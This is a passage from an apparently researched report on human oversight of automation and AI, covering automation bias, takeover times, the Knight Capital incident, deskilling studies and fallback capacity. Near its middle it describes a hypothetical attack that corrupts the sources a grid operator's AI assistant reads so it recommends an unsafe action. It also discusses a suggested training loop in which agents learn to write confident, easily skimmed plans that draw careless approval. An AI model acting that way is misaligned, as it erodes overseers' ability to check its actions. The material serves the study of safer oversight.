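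Zerilli and colleagues therefore advise against using such tools for high-stakes decisions, with narrow exceptions, unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. They prefer that people and software each do part of the work, rather than having a person only watch.

The number of errors that get past a reviewer equals the number the system makes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. An improvement that reduces the system's errors could therefore let more of them through, if it also causes the reviewer to miss a large enough share of those that remain.

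| Errors per 1,000 cases | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 10 | 70% | 7 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The middle system makes a quarter as many errors as the first, but more errors get through because the reviewer misses seven times as large a share. This effect is limited because reviewers can't miss more than 100% of errors. If they already miss 40%, and a new system makes less than 40% as many errors as the old one, fewer errors will get through even if the reviewers stop reading. The argument therefore applies best where people are very good at catching errors and the new system is only moderately better than the old one.

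In a flight simulator, students with an automated aid missed many events that people without it almost never missed, but they still did better overall. The aid was a net benefit if all events mattered equally, but dangerous if missing an event it didn't announce would have caused a crash.

The mammogram experiment suggests a change to Zerilli's theory, under which readers should have become wary because the suggestions they received were wrong in 30% of the later cases. Many did not, probably because they had first seen ten correct suggestions and received no clear signal when later ones were wrong. A system's reputation may affect vigilance more than its true reliability, especially in work where errors take months to discover. The false debts in Australia and the outdated target record at Minab both remained in systems that people had reason to treat as authoritative.

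It is also hard to show that a system is reliable enough for supervisors' inattention not to matter. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, an organisation would need to check about 30,000 independent cases without finding an error. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, which may not resemble a record cold spell on a power grid or a panic in a bond market.

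### Explanations, training and accountability

Explanations often fail to help because people find it hard to tell a good explanation from a plausible one. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became less accurate, by 11.3 percentage points, when the AI advising them had a systematic bias. Showing them image-based explanations of the AI's advice made no significant difference to this loss. The citations in the dermatology trial were more informative, since the model was right in 93% of cases with a supporting citation and 66% of those without. But this made wrong answers with citations more dangerous, because doctors had good reason to trust them.

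Training has reduced some errors. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs. Those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which fits the idea that a lapse of attention is harder to correct than a bad habit. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error.

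General training in AI does not seem to be enough to make people notice its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Doctors given suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those given correct suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have prevented some mistakes.

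The evidence on whether accountability helps people notice automation errors is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. A bank that requires an analyst to sign each decision therefore cannot assume that signing will make the analyst more careful.

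The most encouraging recent result comes from giving reviewers a second opinion on the system's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

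The traffic light showed doctors where to look, which is more useful than asking them to be careful everywhere. It also gave them new information about each case, so the gain did not come from the doctors' vigilance alone. But the light is also another automated system that people may come to trust too much. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green next to a wrong answer, and the doctor will have even less reason to question it.

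## Can a person take back control in time?

A supervisor who spots an error may still be too late to prevent the harm. Prevention is possible only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time to harm.

The time needed to take back control runs from the system's error until the person's action takes effect. An action can take a long time to have an effect, for example when a grid operator cuts scheduled power sales. The total excludes the time needed to restore the service afterwards.

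Harm often builds up over time. When it does, a late intervention still limits the damage, but every minute spent on any of the four steps adds to it.

| | Trading fault | Grid cascade | Wrongful benefit debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Knight Capital, 2012 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Grant Bauserman, Michigan, 2014–2015 |
| Time to harm | Losses began at once and averaged about $10 million a minute | About 22 seconds from the first disconnection to the break with the European grid | About six months until the agency took his tax refund |
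| Time people needed | About 45 minutes | Longer than they had | About nine months until the agency cancelled its findings |
| Slowest step | Diagnosing and deciding | Acting, because operators connected the equipment by hand | Deciding |

Bauserman protested in time, but only the agency could cancel its findings, so telling him sooner would not have helped much. Delaying collection during appeals, as Michigan later agreed to do, would have left more time before the harm occurred.

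### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody wanted it to trade, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

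Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The firm had written new code for SMARS because the New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors that day. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

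A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it did not detect that the parent order was complete.

The first warning came at about 8:01, when an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had about 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened, roughly twice as long as the faulty trading lasted. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the problem after the market opened either.

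When trading began, 212 customer orders set off 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff quickly noticed that something was wrong because they saw large positions building up in one account as the market opened.

Finding the cause was much harder. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. The main monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts, and became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept sending orders.

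In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a new fault, but here it made matters worse because it left those servers with Power Peg too, and further customer orders set it off.

Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its order does not separate the time spent diagnosing the problem from the time spent deciding what to do, but together they evidently took up nearly all of the 45 minutes. The Citigroup trader who entered a mistaken order in 2022 cancelled the rest of it within 14 minutes, probably helped by knowing which order to cancel.

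Knight's staff did not need to understand the fault before stopping it. Stopping at once is worthwhile on average if the chance that a fault is real, multiplied by the loss per minute if it is, exceeds the cost per minute of disconnecting. With a potential loss of $10 million a minute, even a 10% chance justifies disconnecting if that costs less than $1 million a minute. The staff did not know the size of the loss, and disconnecting would have left customers' orders unfilled. But someone could have worked out the rule and chosen a threshold in advance.

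Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### What people lose when they only watch

People take longer to diagnose a problem when they have not been following what the system was doing. Following it gives them what researchers call *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, an operator who opened an important valve a minute ago knows that it is open, while one who has not been following the system may know that the valve is important but not whether it is open.

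Bainbridge's manual operators could respond quickly partly because they kept running predictions about the plant. People also tend to remember what they chose themselves better than what they only saw. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets for pilots. When the pilots kept the final decision to release a weapon, they responded faster in a monitoring task than under full automation.

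The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend its findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a system does more of a task or takes over later stages, such as choosing and acting. The "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails.

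| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These are rank correlations. +1 would mean that the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern. They show how consistently the measure rose or fell, not by how much, so a statistically significant delay of one second can count as much as a crash.

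The trade-off was sharpest when automation began to choose actions as well as supply information. In six studies that covered this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure is weaker evidence because it appears to come from only two of the six studies. Still, it fits the idea that making choices keeps people informed. Planners who receive a demand forecast and schedule the power plants themselves should be readier to take over than planners who watch a program do both.

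### Does the trade-off apply to professionals?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students. One of those four tested military staff on tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the findings may hold for simple laboratory tasks, but that there is little evidence for them in complex work.

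Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different amounts of automated help. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they report that the crews' awareness rose with more automation. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning got similar results in other simulator studies. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes one from 2009 in which automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power. Experts identified 17 moments when the operators had probably lost track of events, but further analysis did not find the expected decline in performance. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming performance during failures. However,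 most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone, whereas a real control room has a licensed crew.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with licensed crews was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The part that failed was a valve in the plant. The automated assistant kept working, so the crews never had to take over from broken automation.
- The awareness test asked which measurements mattered, when it should have asked for their current values.
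- The operators themselves reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off.

The first objection matters most for intervention. A crew with a stuck valve and a working assistant is much better off than FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, whose alarm software had failed. Still, Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that more automation does not necessarily make experts worse at handling a fault in the plant, which is a common kind of emergency. They are also right to criticize the student experiments, since a few hours of practice are a poor substitute for years in a control room. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect on real work is still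 an open question.

Most experiments may understate the problem because they make the automation fail several times in one session, which puts people on their guard. People are often worse at detecting the first failure than later ones, and an operator of a reliable system may wait years for the first. A company that wants to know how its own crews would cope should therefore make the automation itself fail in a drill, preferably without announcing when.

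### Why a few seconds in a car can mean much longer elsewhere

Research on automated driving provides the most precise measurements of how quickly people take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Each time ran from an alert or an event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Drivers tended to respond faster in urgent situations, after an earlier practice takeover, and when they heard or felt the alert. They were slower when they had been holding a device or looking at something else.

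*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers in Zhang and colleagues' data took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control, with individual averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were slow partly because they had no reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from a separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, but those drivers may have been trained testers who were watching for trouble.

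Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because a few people take much longer than the rest. In one study cited by Liang and colleagues, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 100 more than 9.5. A car that allowed only the average time would give a large share of drivers too little time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, similarly point out that collisions come from the extreme cases. They add that their figures measure how fast drivers took over, not how well.

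Giving drivers more time improves the outcome only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that a takeover request that comes too early may seem like a false alarm, and a driver who ignores it is in danger. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a margin.

These times do not apply directly to a bank or a control room, because takeover studies simplify most of the intervention. The driver gets one clear signal, can usually see the problem through the windscreen, and does not need anyone's permission to brake. At Knight, the signal was a growing number in a shared account, the cause was on a server, and staff had no rule for disconnecting the server. Driving studies also stop timing when the driver first steers or brakes, whereas a power engineer's first command may begin an hour's work. Drivers have usually practised the manual task for years, while a supervisor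 may never have done the software's task by hand.

People in other sectors also differ in how quickly they can take back control. If a trading desk takes four minutes on average to stop a faulty program, and irreparable damage begins after five, the desk will probably act too late on some days, especially when the only person who knows the system is away.

### AI agents that act faster than people can review

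*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, examines how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure. According to the survey, operators traditionally protected these services on the assumption that people set the pace of decisions, an assumption that AI agents undermine. It also covers the question of who or what has "control authority", meaning real control over the outcome, once something goes wrong. A supervisor may have the formal power to stop an agent but lose it in practice because the handover is confusing or the agent has already acted.

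A person reviewing an automated agent's actions can quickly fall behind. Suppose the agent takes 30 actions a minute and the reviewer can check two. After an hour, the agent has taken 1,800 actions and the reviewer has checked 120. If the reviewer checks them in order, they won't reach a mistake made at the end of that hour until 14 hours later.

If an agent takes *a* actions a minute and a reviewer checks *r*, an action taken after *t* minutes is checked *t*(*a*/*r* − 1) minutes later. When the agent acts 15 times as fast as the reviewer checks, every minute it runs adds 14 minutes to the delay. Hiring a second reviewer would reduce this to 6.5 minutes, but the delay would still grow for as long as the agent kept working.

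Requiring approval before each action would eliminate the delay, but the agent could then take only two actions a minute. Checking a random fifteenth of the actions would keep the reviewer up to date but leave the rest unread. A delay of 14 hours may be acceptable if the agent is drafting reports that nobody will read until next week, but it is far too long if the agent is making payments.

Thapa and colleagues propose that operators measure "detection-to-containment latency", the time from discovering a problem to stopping it from spreading. This would be useful at a firm like Knight, which noticed its problem quickly but was slow to stop it. By itself, though, the measure would make a system whose errors stay hidden look better than it is, because it leaves out the time before detection. In Ohio in 2003, operators could have contained the problem quickly once they understood it and still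 have acted too late.

In the survey's main example, which is hypothetical, a grid operator uses an AI assistant that reads manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. Other software then reuses the false information, which makes the problem harder to contain. The example illustrates how an action approved in a moment can be slow to undo, because people may have to find every other system that relied on the false information.

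### Protection that acts before people can

A service can be safe even if nobody could intervene in time, because automatic protection often acts faster than the fault develops. Reactor protection systems and relays on power lines do this. Nuclear plants also have interlocks, which block dangerous actions. When a fault develops too fast for people to intervene, requiring a person to approve each response would make the service more dangerous.

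The Knight case shows how much money such protection could have saved. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it bought and shares it sold short (sold without owning). That is an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. If the loss had shrunk in proportion to the position, it would have been around $140,000 instead of $460 million. This is a rough estimate, because the account also held other positions and the pace of trading varied. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because it already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

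Automatic protection can also give people time to think. Once a limit has stopped trading, staff can spend an hour finding the cause without losing another $10 million every minute. They still have to decide when it is safe to restart, but people are usually better suited to that decision than to reacting at a computer's speed.

But protection works only against the kinds of faults it was designed for. In Ohio a relay treated a heavy load as a short circuit, and in Spain the power plants' efforts to protect themselves deepened the collapse. Knight had a control that rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not cover opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. Even for the orders it covered, the control could not have detected that SMARS was repeatedly sending the same order at a reasonable price.

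Companies also tend to protect themselves against the last accident they had. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market had opened. The firm changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after its first trade. According to the SEC, Knight did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Ten months later, one of them, SMARS, sent mistaken orders to the market.

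## Do people lose the skills they would need to take over?

Automatic protection can stop a fault, but people still have to find the cause and keep the service going in the meantime, and they may no longer know how. Skills fade when people stop using them, newcomers may never acquire them if the system does the work they would have learned from, and experienced staff take their knowledge with them when an organisation cuts jobs.

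Suppose a power company's ten forecasters start using a model to predict demand. If all ten stay, they may get rusty, but some practice could restore their skill. If one veteran retires each year and each replacement has only ever used the model, then after seven years only three of the ten have forecast by hand, even though the team is the same size and no veteran has forgotten anything. If the company instead dismisses eight forecasters when the model arrives, it loses most of its expertise at once, and the remaining two can't replace it by practicing. The company could detect all three losses by tracking who has forecast by hand and when they last did it, whereas headcount would show only the dismissals.

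### Airline pilots who could still fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year but had rarely done the tasks that the aircraft usually did for them.

The researchers had the pilots fly with and without the autopilot, then navigate without the flight computer. They also secretly disabled the failure warnings for three instruments or groups of instruments, then made those instruments fail.

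| Task | Pilots who practised it at least sometimes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand, without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer | 2 of 16 | No significant difference from the autopilot on arrival, the only phase in which pilots flew both ways |
| Navigating without the flight computer | 0 of 16 | Only one pilot made no significant error |
| Recognising faulty instruments | 7 of 16, in airline training | Nearly all noticed each fault, but only 9 of 16 diagnosed the faulty heading indicator |

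Noticing a fault was easier for the pilots than dealing with it. When the altimeter was wrong, five pilots did not check the correct ones elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

The pilots took the tests only once, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe is better evidence of skill loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

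Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade, but these results suggest that thinking skills are more vulnerable. This is a concern for control rooms and trading desks, where taking over mostly means working out what is wrong. The pilots had also thoroughly learned to fly by hand before they began to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to future pilots if airlines reduce this early training.

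### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

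This was an observational study, so other changes at the centres could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have caused the drop. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

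After the AI system was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without it before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate AI's benefits because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. That could explain why AI looked helpful after its introduction, but a change in patients or workload would more easily explain why detection with AI was lower than the earlier rate without it.

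A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and 30.0% after they stopped. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors showed a significant change.

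Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If AI only gets doctors into the habit of waiting for its marks, the effect could disappear once they stop using it. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a substantial loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Those doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

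*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors that also found no decline in examinations without AI. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. However, three years of experience could have hidden some loss of skill. The Polish result is therefore an early warning that later studies have not confirmed. In an exchange of letters with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors, three of the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

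### Programmers learning something new

A randomized experiment gives much firmer evidence that AI can keep people from learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

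The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and did not finish the programming tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. They probably learned from fixing the extra errors.

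How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
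| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers in the last three rows used AI and still learned. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who learned may just have been more curious or more able. The experiment shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that telling people to ask for explanations would prevent this. It also lasted about an hour and covered a library that the participants did not need for their jobs, so they may have had little reason to learn it properly.

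Two other studies also link AI use to weaker skills, but they are less convincing evidence that AI is the cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Skills grew more slowly where there were signs that AI was replacing practice, except among users linked to elite competitions. The study suggests that qualifying for these competitions filters out people who let AI replace their practice. Employers could similarly test new staff without AI before letting them supervise it.

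Without such tests, the loss is easy to miss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use show how people apply the skills they have, but little about whether they are forming new ones. A bank's junior analysts could clear more cases every month while learning very little about fraud. The paper doesn't claim that AI has already eroded learning on a large scale.

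None of these studies tested traders, grid operators, intelligence analysts or benefits officials. People in these jobs do work that resembles the pilots' fault-finding and the programmers' debugging, but they also have colleagues, procedures and much longer training. The size of the skill losses in these studies is therefore a poor guide to what a bank or a power company should expect.

### Does supervising AI agents make people worse at it?

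Mitchell and colleagues argue that delegating more to agents weakens people's skill and attention, because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge. People then approve more of what the agent proposes without examining it. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage even more careless approval.

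The evidence covers only parts of this sequence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on over-reliance and on programmers who feel distant from the code they have to review, as well as a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But brain activity during assisted writing doesn't measure what someone can later do alone. A programmer who feels distant from the code may have lost track of what it does without losing the ability to program. Reading the code for a few hours could fix that, while a lost skill might take months to rebuild.

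The conclusion that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. The training loop is more speculative, and the paper calls it "potential".

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This explains why agents are harder to supervise, but not why people would get worse at supervising them with experience. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent interrupted it more often than beginners did, which suggests that at least some people keep paying attention.

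### When losing a skill does no harm

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Few engineers could use a slide rule now, and bridges are no less safe for it. Van de Sande and colleagues apply similar reasoning to medicine. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

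Losing a skill is harmless if the following conditions hold:

- The system, together with the people who use it, does the job at least as well as skilled people did before, including in unusual cases.
- If the system fails, a separate automatic system takes over, the service can stop safely, or there is time to relearn the skill.
- Supervisors can tell whether the system is working without having the skill themselves.

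A relay on a power line comes close to meeting all three conditions. Nobody could disconnect a short circuit by hand within a few cycles, so there was no skill to lose, and engineers can test the relay with instruments. A demand forecast may fail the last condition, because a planner who has never made a forecast may not recognise an absurd one before a record cold spell. The Polish centres' results do not clearly meet the first, since doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had previously found without it.

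Even a rarely needed skill can be worth keeping. Suppose a company handles 100,000 cases a year, and its automated system is down for 1,000 of them. The system gets 1% of cases wrong, staff who practice regularly get 2% wrong, and rusty staff get 10% wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors in the 99,000 ordinary cases | Errors in the 1,000 cases during failures |
|---|---|---|
| Practised staff, no system | 1,980 | 20 |
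| System, with rusty staff as the fallback | 990 | 100 |
| System, with practised staff as the fallback | 990 | 20 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the system is worthwhile even with rusty staff, because it cuts the total number of errors from 2,000 to 1,090. But it may fail when errors do the most harm, such as during a market panic. If an error during a failure does more than about 12 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the company with rusty staff would be better off without the system. With practised staff, the company is better off with the system however harmful those errors are, leaving aside the cost of the practice.

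### Does practice without the system preserve skill?

Aviation has the longest experience with this question. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots who have not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but pilots may fly by instruments only if they have done so within the past six months. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable.

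The study of pilots only partly supports this guidance. Hand-flying skills held up well even among pilots who seldom practised them. None of the pilots had recently practised navigating without the flight computer, so the study cannot show whether practice would have helped. The seven who had practised recognising faulty instruments did no better at it than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

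What people practise therefore seems to matter. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but kept using the display that showed them how to steer. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough to keep pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp. They recommend some practice without the display, and more frequent practice in navigation and fault-finding, which pilots could do in flight, in regular training or on a computer simulator.

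In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues and *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper from a European transplant society, recommend regular "AI-off" practice. Yet the Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after the system arrived. If AI caused the drop in detection, working without it that often was not enough to prevent the drop. One possible reason is that doctors get no feedback during an ordinary examination about adenomas they miss.

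Practice is more likely to help if people make the judgement themselves and then learn whether they were right. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that they record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation. Planners at a power company could easily do this by writing their own demand forecast before opening the model's, then comparing both with the next day's demand. A fraud analyst might have to wait weeks to learn whether a judgement was right, so old cases with known outcomes would be more useful for practice. Grid operators cannot safely practise emergencies on a live network, so they need a simulator.

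Van de Sande and colleagues also advise hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Other organisations could do the same to find out whether their practice sessions work, because good results with the system can hide a decline in what people can do without it.

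## Can an organisation stop using a system it relies on?

Practice can keep people able to do a job by hand, but an organisation also needs enough of them to handle its workload. Suppose a benefits agency handles 20,000 cases a day with AI and could handle 4,000 by hand. Its director has the authority to switch the software off and can do it in a minute. If the director does so, 20,000 new cases arrive the next day, and by evening 16,000 people are still waiting for an answer. Unless the software is doing serious harm, the director will probably switch it back on.

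The consultancy Control Risks recommends that leaders ask whether they can see an AI system, stop it, reverse what it has done, and replace it. The director can stop the software but has no adequate replacement.

A weak substitute also makes people slower to stop a faulty system. The director has to weigh the likely harm against the cost of going without the system, as Knight Capital's staff did. Suppose a fault would do £10 million of harm a day. If going without the system costs the agency £1 million a day, the director should stop it once the chance of a fault passes 10%. If going without it costs £8 million a day, the director should wait until the chance passes 80%. Both choices are sensible, but the agency with the weak substitute keeps issuing wrong decisions while its staff gather more evidence.

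### What a fallback needs

| Requirement | What the agency would need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Enough people who can decide cases by hand | They have retired, or the same emergency needs them elsewhere |
| Data | Applications and payment records that staff can open during the outage | The records open only through the failed software |
| Procedures | Rules on which cases to take first and what evidence is enough | The manual describes forms that the agency abolished years ago |
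| Authority | Someone on duty who may start the fallback, and staff who may approve payments | Only the software's account has permission to release money |
| Rehearsal | A realistic trial, including a busy day | The agency has tested the plan only in a meeting |

A gap in one row can make the others nearly worthless. Fifty trained caseworkers can do very little if they cannot open the files.

Staff are probably the hardest to replace quickly. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, Price (2026) warns that training and career paths could collapse if governments or employers assume that permanent automation is near, which might leave too few people to do essential work. Price proposes a reserve of critical workers. This would suit a short emergency better than a lasting return to manual work, and reservists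 who left years ago would need practice and working accounts before they could help much.

Even a working fallback may not have enough capacity for the day the system fails. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) describes how the software that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft broke down on the Sunday before Thanksgiving, one of the busiest travel days in the United States. Crews used manual workarounds, but the failure still delayed more than 1,000 flights. The same crews might have coped much better on a quieter day.

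### The backlog after the system returns

If the agency's software fails for five days, staff can handle 4,000 of each day's 20,000 cases. The other 16,000 a day add up to a backlog of 80,000. If the restored software can handle 24,000 cases a day, it can process the 20,000 new ones and 4,000 from the backlog. Clearing the backlog then takes another 20 days, so the outage disrupts the agency's work for 25 days in total.

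In general,

days to clear = days of outage × (daily arrivals − manual capacity) / (restored capacity − daily arrivals).

| Arrangement | Backlog after five days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80,000 | 20 |
| Staff can handle 8,000 cases a day by hand | 60,000 | 15 |
| Staff keep working by hand after the software returns, adding 4,000 a day | 80,000 | 10 |
| Restored software can handle only 21,000 a day | 80,000 | 80 |

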